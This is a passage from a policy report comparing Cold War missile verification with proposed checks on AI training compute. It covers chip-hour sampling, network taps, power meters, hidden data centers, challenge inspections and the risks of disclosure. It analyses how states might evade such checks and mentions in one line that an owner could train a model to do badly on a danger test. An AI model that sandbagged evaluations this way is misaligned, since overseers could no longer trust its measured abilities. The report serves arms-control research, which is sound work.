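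Sampling works much better here than it did for missiles because a large training run has so many pieces. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours on H100s. If the verifier has one in every 10,000 chip-hours repeated, it can expect to pick about 28 from that run, and the chance of picking none is less than one in a trillion. Checking a state with 100,000 chips at this rate would occupy only about ten chips at the neutral center, but the center would also need a record of everything that other chips had sent to the ones under review.

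A sample can expose a false record, but not work that the owner never recorded. Suppose chips spend 20 minutes of each hour on permitted work and 40 on a forbidden model, and the owner submits only the permitted work, claiming that it took the full hour. Every sample will give the right result, so the verifier also needs independent evidence of how much work the chips did.

### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

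The chip could supply this evidence. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data private during processing and can produce signed statements about the software that is running. Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chip could reveal the most about its use. But one government would have to trust a chip designed by a company in the other's country. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

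Network taps, which are devices on the network cables, are easier to trust. A tap doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could build it together at an older factory or test it thoroughly. The taps would compute codes from all the data passing between chips. A forbidden run spread over many chips would create traffic that did not match the owner's records. Inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the taps.

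The third source is electricity. If power meters show that a hall ran at full load all day, but the recorded jobs should have taken only eight hours, the owner must account for the other 16. This check requires estimating how long a job should take and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

If that estimate can be wrong by 5 percent, a state with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough to finish a banned run in a little over two days. The SS-25 inspections could tolerate a 5 percent error because seven extra centimeters of cover cannot hold another reentry vehicle. Power measurements can therefore help catch large gaps in the records, but they are too imprecise to enforce a low training limit without the taps.

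In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that the missile precedent applies to AI at all. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors distinguished SS-20s from SS-25s by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that such checks worked because experts could compare a physical measurement with an objective standard, and that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance.

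Their objection is strong against a ban on models with dangerous abilities. The neutral center could prove which model an owner had trained, but experts would still have to agree on a test for danger, and an owner might train the model to do badly on it. The objection is much weaker against a limit on the number of operations in a run, because chip-hours, network traffic and electricity can be measured. But Baker and colleagues point out that proving a run stayed below the limit does not prove that the limit was low enough to prevent harm.

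### How close the designs are to working

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think states could introduce the version based on confidential computing quickly on chips that already have it, but that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of chips. Devices outside the chip might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install, though they say the cost, difficulty and time of deploying network devices at scale remain uncertain.

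Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. Until this building and testing is well advanced, they expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices. States could soon use staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

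The history of missile verification also suggests that several months is optimistic. CargoScan was one X-ray machine at one gate, yet technical delays and Soviet objections kept it from working until more than two years after the INF Treaty was signed. Network taps would raise similar objections at every data center. The most practical lesson from CargoScan and the SS-25 cover is to hold joint demonstrations before an agreement takes effect, so that both sides know what a normal reading looks like.

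### What dispersal adds

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small data centers too. The next table shows what this could mean for a state with 100,000 H100s. The monitoring equipment cost of $200,000 per site is an illustrative assumption, and the price of about $31,000 per chip comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

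| Sites | Chips per site | Monitoring cost as a share of chip cost | Time for one site to finish a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.06 percent | 1.2 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 percent | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6 percent | 116 days |

Monitoring gets more expensive as the number of sites grows, but each site becomes less useful to a cheater. With ten sites, an owner who secretly disables the equipment at one of them gains 10,000 chips. With 1,000 sites, the owner would have to do this at 100 of them to gain the same number. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 87 percent.

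This advantage disappears if every site uses the same device and the owner finds a flaw in it, because the owner can then exploit that flaw everywhere. Each site should therefore have at least two devices of different designs, one from each side, and their readings should be compared. That would raise the cost further.

More sites would also mean more false alarms. If each site had one unexplained fault a year, a state with 1,000 sites would have almost three a day. The SS-25 cover took years of diplomacy, and a commission could not give every faulty tap the same attention. The agreement would need a fixed sequence of responses, perhaps starting with repeating the computation and ending with inspecting the hardware.

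Traffic between sites is harder to police than traffic inside one. Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run exchanged updates so briefly that its outgoing data averaged at most about 6 megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video uses. A speed limit low enough to prevent such training would severely disrupt many ordinary sites. A better approach is to put a tap on every outside connection and compare the codes recorded at both ends. If one site records sending an update and no declared site records receiving it, the owner has to explain where it went.

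Installing this equipment would normally reveal each site's address to the verifier. One way to avoid that is to install the taps and meters in a container of chips at a central depot, seal it in front of inspectors and let the owner take it to a secret location. Harack and colleagues list this idea, intended for armed forces, as a subject for research. Of all the proposals for compute, it is the closest to the mobile missile precedent. The container would leave the depot sealed, much as a missile left Votkinsk in its canister, and the verifier could recall a few containers at random to check the seals and read the stored records.

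The weakness is that the owner would have unsupervised access to the container for months. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tamper-proof enclosures. Until these exist, records from hidden sites will be weak evidence, as will records from the devices that would have to run unattended during a crisis.

The neutral center does not need such secrecy, because it would be small and an attack on it would interrupt the checks without shutting down either state's AI services. But it would briefly hold some of the most valuable models in the world, making it a prime target for spies. Several small centers, each handling only fragments of a model, would be safer than one large center.

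### Whether the codes can still be trusted

All these designs rely on cryptography in three ways. The owner must not be able to find two sets of data that produce the same code, or it could record one and later present the other. The digital signatures that identify chips and taps must be impossible to forge. The encryption must keep the owner's data secret on its way to the neutral center.

In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography. The US government said on December 2 that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately and that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The statement does not name the affected systems. It also leaves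 open whether they include elliptic curves, the basis of many digital signatures (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026).

Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can therefore say whether they would break a verification design. The signatures and the encrypted links are the obvious concerns. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers. One of those standards builds signatures entirely from the kind of function that would produce the codes, which is mildly reassuring about the codes too, although they also depend on a stronger property of that function than the signatures do.

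The AI-found attacks with published details do not threaten the designs either. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) describes a much faster attack on a version of AES, a common encryption method, that uses only seven of the usual ten rounds. The attack is still impractical, and full AES remains unbroken. Anthropic's researchers also published new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards, but Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that these attacks pose no immediate danger.

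Designers should therefore use post-quantum methods from the start and make them replaceable in equipment that is already sealed and spread across hundreds of sites. The political problem is harder to fix, because the two companies reported their findings to the US government and do not plan to publish their methods. A Chinese negotiator would have to assume that the US government knows how to forge some signatures that China still considers safe, and would have good reason to reject any device that uses them.

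## Finding missiles and data centers that were never declared

Inspectors can use serial numbers, seals and network taps to check only what a state has declared. A missile assembled in secret has no entry in the database, and a data center built in secret has no tap on its cables. A state may therefore have undeclared missiles or data centers even if every declared item matches the records.

### START's search for secret assembly

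START focused on the places best equipped to make missiles in secret, because neither superpower wanted to let foreign inspectors enter any building they chose. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could begin "suspect-site" inspections 165 days after the treaty took effect. Inspectors visited facilities on an agreed list to help confirm that nobody there was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages.

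A government that planned to cheat therefore knew which buildings to avoid. It would have had to assemble its missiles without the equipment and experienced workers of the listed plants, which is difficult but possible. Visits to suspect plants and missile bases also counted against the same yearly quota, so each visit to a plant meant one fewer to a base.

Closed sites were another obvious hiding place, since an abandoned base already has roads, garages and fences. Each side could make three visits a year to facilities the other had closed under the treaty, to confirm that the sites still met the standards for elimination.

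At any other building, a side could only raise its concern and ask for a visit. For most of the country, it relied on satellites, which could look anywhere but would miss some things. According to a Soviet note on mobile missiles, probably from about 1990 and translated in Podvig (2021), the United States had three reconnaissance satellites in the late 1980s. A division of SS-25s had a patrol area of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometers, and the note did not treat three satellites as a serious threat to it. But it predicted that better satellites would make relying on mobile missiles risky from around 2000. Anyone hiding missiles for many years has the same problem, because the hiding place has to work against sensors that do not exist yet.

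START listed the places where mobile missiles were permitted, so a single satellite photograph of one anywhere else was evidence of a violation. A country could keep its illegal missiles under a roof to avoid being caught this way, but then it could not take them out to train crews or flight-test them.

### What American analysts saw at Plesetsk

The dispute over the SS-16 shows how hard it was to settle a suspicion without such rules. SALT II banned this mobile ICBM in 1979 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had tested the missile at Plesetsk, a missile and space center in northern Russia, and American analysts kept watching the site.

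The CIA's *Mobile Missile-Related Activity at Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR* (1980) describes satellite photographs of two facilities built for mobile missiles. In mid-1979, eight formations of troops stood near the entrance to one. At the other, vehicle tracks led to at least two bays of an 11-bay garage. Workers had built new barracks and put up a canvas-covered frame over a rail siding. They were also making full-size models of the vehicles that accompanied the SS-16.

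All this was consistent with a secret SS-16 force, but it also had more innocent explanations. The SS-20, which SALT II allowed, apparently used the same support vehicles, and its bases had similar models for training. The analysts found no direct evidence that either facility was an operational base. They thought the troops might be training or testing equipment for a mobile ICBM.

They also explained that they had not seen the missile vehicles themselves because Plesetsk was often under cloud and a vehicle was almost impossible to detect once it drove under the trees. This was reasonable, but it meant that nobody could clear the Soviet Union on the basis of a photograph that showed no vehicles.

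### From suspicion to a "probable violation"

American officials at first played the matter down. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1982 that claims of an SS-16 deployment went beyond the evidence, according to a March 1984 report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In March 1983 the Defense Department told a senator in writing that it did not believe SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk.

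Ten months later, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "probable violation". In a fact sheet sent to Congress, his administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and said it could not reach a definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). The United States had also never ratified SALT II, which complicated its legal case. The administration argued that any deployment before 1981 broke a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty, and that any later deployment broke only a political commitment.

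The agencies seem to have disagreed about how strong the case was. Acres (1984), in *Soviet violations broader than told*, quoted a State Department official who could not say conclusively whether the SS-16s were deployed but thought they probably were. Acres also reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency believed there were about 180 to 200. A list of alleged Soviet violations in the Congressional Record stated, without the official's caution, that 100 to 200 had been covertly deployed.

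FAS thought the charge was weak. It estimated that 40 to 200 missiles left over from the test program, probably close to 40, were in a warehouse at Plesetsk. A few launchers able to fire them were also at the site. SALT II did not require the Soviet Union to destroy the missiles or the launchers. According to FAS, the administration regarded the missiles as deployed because crews could quickly take them out of the warehouse and load them. The two sides could therefore have agreed on every physical fact and still disagreed about whether there was a violation. START largely removed this problem by limiting stored missiles and launchers as well as deployed ones.

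The United States raised the issue through diplomats and in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance with SALT. FAS suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the spare launchers, and perhaps the missiles, under procedures the commission had agreed on for other weapons. But FAS warned that Moscow might then ask the United States to destroy old Minuteman missiles, and advised leaving the matter alone.

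Gertz (1986) reported that the US government had seen signs of the Soviets removing SS-16s and equipment from Plesetsk since the previous year. The government treated the removal as proof that the missiles had been deployed, though removing missiles from storage would probably have looked much the same.

Later Russian evidence conflicts on whether the SS-16 was deployed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructs the Soviet missile force from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. Its yearly count of ICBMs has no entry for the SS-16, and a separate table puts the missile's 1976 service date in parentheses, which mark systems that were never deployed. But Missilery.info, a reference site that draws on Russian books, states that the first two SS-16 regiments went on combat duty at Plesetsk in February 1976. It lists seven regiments with six launchers each,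 42 in total, and dates their removal to 1986.

Kataev's papers are the better source because they come from inside the Soviet government. But the other account fits the American reports of a removal, and its 42 launchers are close to FAS's lower estimate for the missiles. Perhaps crews kept some missiles ready at a test center without Moscow counting them as part of its regular force. The claim of 200 deployed missiles looks wrong on either account, though the Americans seem to have been right to suspect that something was there.

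### Would the missiles have mattered?

A verifier who suspects a hidden stock has to judge how much it would add to the declared one. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBMs in 1984, the year of Reagan's charge. Its three main types with multiple warheads carried about 5,500 warheads in total, while each SS-16 carried one.

| Hidden SS-16s | Share of the ICBM force | Share of the 5,500 warheads |
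|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 200 | 14 percent | 3.6 percent |

By either measure, 42 missiles would have changed little. Even 200 would have added fewer warheads than 21 of the largest Soviet missiles, which carried ten each.

A peacetime total can be misleading because mobile missiles are meant to survive a first strike that destroys other missiles. The Soviet note that Podvig translated estimated that mobile missiles could hit up to 80 targets in the United States after such a strike. Podvig thinks this assumed the survival of about 50 SS-25s and one train with three ten-warhead missiles. If 42 SS-16s had also survived, they would have increased the number of targets by half. Podvig doubts such differences matter, since he sees no way that a threat to 200 targets would deter an enemy more than a threat to 80.

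The verifier also has to judge how quickly the owner could use what it has hidden. A stored missile needs a launcher and a trained crew, so 200 missiles with only a few launchers are mostly reloads. The missile also has to work. According to FAS, the SS-16's third stage had failed repeatedly and the missile had not flown since 1975, though the CIA report dates the last test to April 1976. Soviet commanders could hardly have relied on it without more tests, which American sensors would probably have detected.

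Judging quality is usually harder than counting. Podvig finds that American intelligence had a good count of Soviet ICBMs but overestimated their accuracy. It estimated that the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, while the Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400 meters. The error made American silos look much more vulnerable than they were.

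### Two hundred thousand missing chips

If a state's account of its 10 million AI chips has an error of 2 percent, 200,000 chips are unexplained. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had about that many in 2025, when it was among the largest in the world. Sites have grown since then, and Epoch AI expected the first 1-gigawatt ones to open in 2026. A gigawatt could power more than 800,000 H100 chips at 1.2 kilowatts each, so the unexplained chips would fill about a quarter of such a site.

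If the agreement is meant only to keep the two states equal in compute, an extra 2 percent, or 200,000 chips out of 10 million, hardly matters. It matters a great deal if the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. At the speed they assume, 200,000 H100s working together could finish a banned run in 83 minutes, and 32 could finish one in a year. Those 32 chips are about 0.0003 percent of 10 million, and no inventory of that size will ever be accurate enough to reveal that they are missing.

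A missing chip is not necessarily a hidden one, but the size of the gap is a clue to its cause. If clerks make 100,000 independent mistakes, and each is as likely to add a chip as to lose one, most cancel out and the total will typically be wrong by only about 300. A gap of 200,000 must therefore have a common cause, such as a false opening declaration, years of unreported failures, or smuggling.

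*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know. These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them. It might hesitate if declaring them exposed its suppliers, so an agreement should probably offer an amnesty for chips that a state declares at the start.

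The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this kind of accounting for nuclear material. It has facilities itemize their material, then compares the lists with reported changes and its own measurements (Krawec, 2026). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec's paper, proposes similar hardware reports for data centers but rates their feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

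The danger from hidden chips, like that from hidden missiles, also depends on how soon their owner could use them. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of noticing a secret project. A state that needs 18 months to build a site and three months to train a model has a 66 percent chance of being noticed before it finishes. If it already has the chips in storage and can install them in an ordinary data center within a month, the project takes four months and the chance falls to 19 percent. Whether suitable buildings exist may therefore matter more than exactly how many chips are missing.

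### Looking for hidden sites

Scher and Thiergart think secret data centers may be hard to detect, which is one reason they would rather track the chips. They still recommend watching for both the data centers and the chips. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images and public information to supplement their main verification methods, but consider these sources less robust. For hidden sites, they look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

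How much satellites could help depends mostly on the size of the site. A single site for all 200,000 chips would need about 240 megawatts, a large substation and months of conspicuous construction. An owner trying to hide the chips would do better to divide them among smaller sites. The table shows how much power each site would then need, and how much heat it would release, averaged over a square 100 meters on each side. That is roughly the area one pixel covers in thermal images from Landsat, an American civilian satellite program.

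| H100s at each site | Sites needed for 200,000 | Power per site | Heat per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 12 megawatts | 1,200 watts |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.2 megawatts | 120 watts |
| 100 | 2,000 | 120 kilowatts | 12 watts |
| 16 | 12,500 | 19 kilowatts | 2 watts |

Strong midday sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. A site with 10,000 chips releases more heat than that per square meter, day and night, and should stand out on a cold night. A site with 100 chips releases about 1 percent as much as the sunlight delivers, and would be very hard to pick out among heated buildings. The detectable signal would be weaker in every case because fans and cooling towers carry much of the heat away into the air. An owner could also send the heat into a river or a district heating system.

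Heat and electricity show that a building uses power, but not what for. A factory may need 12 megawatts, as may a data center that stores photographs. The safest place to hide 10,000 undeclared chips is probably inside a known, ordinary data center, where new construction and a large power bill need no explanation. Analysts would then face much the same problem as those studying Plesetsk, who could see the garages and tracks but not what was inside the garages.

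Purchases can sometimes reveal an undeclared data center, because a site with thousands of chips needs suppliers for its transformers, cooling equipment and network switches. Krawec recommends a public database for AI, modeled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. A version for AI could add shipping records for computer hardware. She rates the idea highly feasible because researchers could set it up without any government's consent, but she accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. Coverage would be thinnest in a country that makes its own equipment and controls its press.

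The remaining option is human sources. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may be able to rely on its own intelligence agencies without the other state's cooperation. But a government often can't show others evidence from spies without endangering the source. In 1984, the State Department official who discussed Plesetsk likewise refused to describe what the United States had observed there.

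Splitting chips among more sites helps the owner hide them only if the difficulty of finding each site rises faster than the number of sites. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of finding any given site with 10,000 chips. If there are 20 such sites, its chance of finding at least one is 88 percent. If the owner instead uses 200 sites with 1,000 chips each, and each is ten times harder to find, the chance is still 87 percent. It falls to 33 percent only if each small site is 50 times harder to find. The difficulty of detecting a site by its heat and power use may well rise fast enough, since a one-megawatt site is hard to pick out in a city. The difficulty of finding one through human sources probably doesn't, because every new site requires more people to know the secret.

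Finding 1,000 hidden chips would establish a violation, but it would not show whether they were the only undeclared chips or a small part of a network of 200,000.

### The right to demand a visit

The usual proposal for investigating a suspected undeclared site is a challenge inspection, in which one state accuses another and inspectors visit the site at short notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for such inspections, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention allows a challenge at any location in a member state, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

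Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states don't make formal challenges when a great power backs the violator. They propose that certain anomalies should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A global monitoring network would look for these anomalies in power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and readings that companies volunteer.

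An alarm set off by data such as grid figor chip export records would help a small state that was afraid to accuse a client of the United States or China. It would help less between the United States and China themselves, because neither is afraid to accuse the other and each controls much of the data. A government hiding a data center could falsify the grid figures for that district. Chip export records are harder to falsify because another country also keeps them, but they don't cover chips that a state makes for itself.

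Automatic triggers would also produce many false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 5,000 large users of electricity and each year flags 80 percent of the hidden data centers among them and 1 percent of the other users. If there are two hidden data centers, it will flag about 52 places a year, and only one or two of those will be hidden data centers. An alarm should therefore lead first to a request for an explanation and a closer look by satellite, and to a visit only if doubts remain.

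A simpler remedy would be a yearly inspection quota like START's. Each side was expected to use its quota, so inspectors didn't have to accuse anyone before they visited a base. A compute agreement could give each side a few visits a year to unlisted buildings of its choice, with no reason required. Visits would then be routine, and a government could act on secret intelligence without revealing it. The host would worry about spying, so the agreement might let inspectors check only for AI chips and the power and cooling to run them.

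Inspectors would not need to reach a suspected data center as quickly as a missile on a truck. An owner with two days' warning could remove 10,000 chips, but would have to load about 139 heavy racks and move them on roads under satellite surveillance. The 12-megawatt power supply and the cooling plant would still be there when the inspectors arrived, and an owner who had described the building as a warehouse would have to explain them.

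A state with something to hide might refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal concealed a more serious one. The United States had no right to ask for entry at Plesetsk, so the Soviet Union never had to refuse.

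## What disclosure costs in survivability, and why the missile rules lapsed

A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, or it may fear what else they would learn. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

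In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use Iraq as one of several cases to argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because information that proves compliance can also help an attacker.

### Two requirements that conflict

In the model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. For an agreement to hold, the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons of its own than keep the agreement.

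If we leave out the model's discount for future gains, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for complying, which a cheater loses on discovery. *G* is what the new weapons would gain, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *G* = 20, *k* = 1 and *S* = 6, τ must be at least 0.375. If inspections that give a 37.5 percent chance of detection would also expose the inspected state to attack, the two states can't agree.

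Coe and Vaynman expect one of three outcomes. If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, states can make a "closed" deal with no inspections, as in SALT I. If not, they need an "open" deal with inspections, which is possible only when the inspections don't reveal too much. Otherwise there is no deal. The conflict between detecting cheating and limiting what inspections reveal is worst when the weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when the same buildings contain other secrets.

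The INF Treaty on mobile missiles is the theory's example of an open deal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The second round of talks produced a narrower plan, which put monitors and a sensor outside the factory at Votkinsk. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. That change of mind doesn't fit the theory well, because the same inspections became acceptable partly through politics. The theory identifies the problem negotiators have to solve, but it can't predict how much exposure a particular government will tolerate.

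### What START told an attacker

START gave each side the coordinates and diagrams of the other's missile bases, along with the number of launchers at each. Notices and recalls for inspection also revealed some routines, such as how quickly a base could bring its launchers back. The treaty did not reveal where a launcher was within its deployment area, or anything about its location during a crisis dispersal.

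Disclosing the coordinates of the bases did little to make the launchers more vulnerable, since satellites could find the garages anyway. Their ability to leave the bases protected them. Suppose one warhead can destroy any launcher within 5 kilometers, and a launcher can drive at 25 kilometers an hour in any direction. An attacker who knows where the launcher was some time ago must cover the whole circle it could have reached since.

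| Age of the position when the warheads arrive | Distance the launcher could have driven | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.5 km | 7 |
| 2 hours | 50 km | 100 |
| 8 hours | 200 km | 1,600 |

After eight hours the circle is as large as the biggest deployment area START allowed, so an attacker learns nothing new from an older position. Roads, rivers and forests would narrow the search in practice, but attacking one base's launchers with 1,600 warheads would still use more than a quarter of the 6,000 that START allowed each side. The treaty's late reports on relocating launchers were therefore nearly useless for targeting. Launchers that stayed in their garages did not have this protection, with or without a treaty.

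### Can modern sensors find the missiles anyway?

If an attacker could follow every launcher continuously, its information would always be fresh, and the concealment that START preserved would be worth little.

Bracken thinks major powers are approaching this ability. Drones, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and insiders can now supply evidence about the same missile, and AI can combine it. He doesn't expect any one sensor to be enough. He expects rapid progress because most of the technology comes from commercial companies.

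Recent wars give this view some support. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran's mobile missiles. Israel, which had spent years infiltrating Iran, claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the prewar force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in each later wave. The paper also models an American attack on China in the 2030s, in which at most 22 launchers survive even with China's mobile ICBMs on high alert.

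Radar satellites, which can image the ground at night and through cloud, have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

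But they doubt that watching the ground is the same as tracking missiles. Each small radar covers about a hundredth of the area that a 2007 design would have covered, and ordinary cameras can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time. The owner can also use jammers, decoys and disguise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked exactly like a common semi-truck, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. An attacker can't be sure its software would cope with tricks that the owner is saving for a war. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, similarly questioned whether space radar could track China's missiles persistently, though he did not think they were certain to survive an attack by the huge American arsenal.

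Israel's success is also weaker evidence than it appears. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, about 240 were left, and an attack that left an enemy with 240 nuclear missiles would have failed. CSIS itself says such an attack on China would be very difficult, partly because American aircraft might not control the sky and the United States would have to hold back many warheads to deter Russia.

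Mobile missiles are probably less safe than they were in 1991, especially in their garages, but there is no public evidence that anyone can track a whole dispersed force at once. Better sensors reduce how much the owner needs to tell the verifier, but they also make the owner more nervous about disclosing anything. The Soviet semi-truck would have hidden its missile from satellite counts as well as from attack, although monitors at a factory gate could still have counted it.

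### Which facts about compute would help an attacker

An attacker can use a data center's coordinates for as long as the building stands. But disclosing them mainly exposes small sites, because outsiders have already mapped many of the largest.

Power connections may be even more sensitive than addresses. If 20 sites get their electricity from three substations, an attacker who knows the connections may need to hit only three targets instead of 20. To limit the number of chips, a verifier needs to know how many megawatts each site can draw, but not which substation supplies it.

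| Data | Value to a verifier | Value to an attacker | Safer way to disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of large sites | High | Low, as many are already known | Publish or exchange in full |
| Addresses of small sites | High | High | Reveal a few at a time, for inspection |
| Power connections | Low | High | Give only the capacity in megawatts |
| Site diagrams | High during a visit | High, especially for sabotage | Show on arrival and take back afterwards |
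| National totals and production counts | High | Low | Exchange in full |
| Serial numbers | High | Low, unless they reveal a chip's model or batch | Use random numbers |

Serial numbers need to be handled with some care because a hacker who knew of a flaw in one batch of chips could use the numbers to find out who owned that batch.

The totals in the table are low-risk for targeting but may still be valuable to spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyze them.

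### Delay, totals and encryption

Delayed disclosure protects things that move, so it would suit shipments of chips or computing sites in containers, which would be somewhere else by the time the rival learned their position. It protects a building much less, because the building will still be there when the report arrives. Delaying records of what chips have done has the same drawback as delay in a crisis, because the owner may have copied a forbidden model before the verifier learns of it.

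Combining small sites into one total hides their addresses only if the reports are infrequent. If a zone's weekly total rises by 5,000 chips just after a satellite has photographed trucks unloading at one building, the rival has probably found a site. A report every six months, as in START's regular data exchange, would combine many deliveries and make each one much harder to trace. But the verifier could then wait six months to learn that the total had changed.

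Encryption lets an owner hand over data now and decide later what to reveal. But a rival could store the encrypted file and learn to read it in ten years, when most of the buildings will still be in use. A list of codes, each computed from an address and a random number, is safer than an encrypted list of addresses. If the random number is long enough, many different addresses would fit the same code, and even unlimited computing power could not show which was the real one.

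Daley wants any monitoring system to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but that nobody has shown the methods would work against a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a neutral body that reveals only whether a state is complying. Relying on neutrality alone is risky, since the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

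For compute, the missile rules support sharing totals and production counts freely but releasing the addresses of small sites sparingly. A site's location can't be made secret again once it is disclosed, which is a good reason to start with the less sensitive data.

### Why the rules loosened in 2010

In 1991 Moscow accepted strict rules for its mobile missiles in return for being allowed to keep them. The rules applied to both sides, but after the United States canceled its own mobile ICBMs, they restricted only Moscow in practice. According to Woolf, this was one reason Russia pressed for looser rules in New START.

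The United States had its own reasons to agree. The Soviet Union had produced dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, whereas Russia was adding fewer than ten. American officials were more confident in their count after 15 years of inspections. They also worried less about Russia reloading its launchers during a nuclear war, since it had never practiced doing so.

The American inspectors at the Votkinsk monitoring post had less to do as missile production fell. One recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. The last monitors left in December 2009, and no permanent post replaced theirs. New START instead required Russia to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel ICBM or submarine-launched missile left its factory.

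With that notice, the United States could point satellites at the factory and later look for the missile's serial number at a base. But it would get no notice of a missile that Russia chose to hide. Monitors at the factory gate would have seen that missile leave, unless Russia had built it somewhere else.

New START dropped the separate limits on mobile missiles and their spares. It also cut the yearly quota of short-notice inspections from 28 to 18, although ten of the 18 each combined two of START's inspections in a single visit. Russia no longer had to shorten the chassis of a retired launcher truck. It could instead remove the missile equipment, repaint the truck and use it for something else.

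### The critics and the government's reply

*New START* (2010), a critique from the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, argued that verification should become stricter as arsenals shrink. It objected to losing the exact count at Votkinsk and the visits to look for secret assembly. It also argued that exchanging data proves nothing, since a cheater would send false data.

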